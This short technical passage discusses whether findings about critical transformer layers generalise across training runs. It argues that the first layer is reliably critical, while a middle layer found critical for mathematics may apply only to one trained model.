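The first layer of a transformer is probably critical in every training run, because its position gives it a distinct function and it stands out in many independently trained models. The position of a critical middle layer is less certain, because neighbouring middle layers have the same architecture and start with random weights. A function that ends up in layer 15 in one run could end up in layer 14 or 16 in another. If so, the finding that layer 15 is critical for mathematics would apply to one trained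 model and its later versions, but not to the architecture in general.
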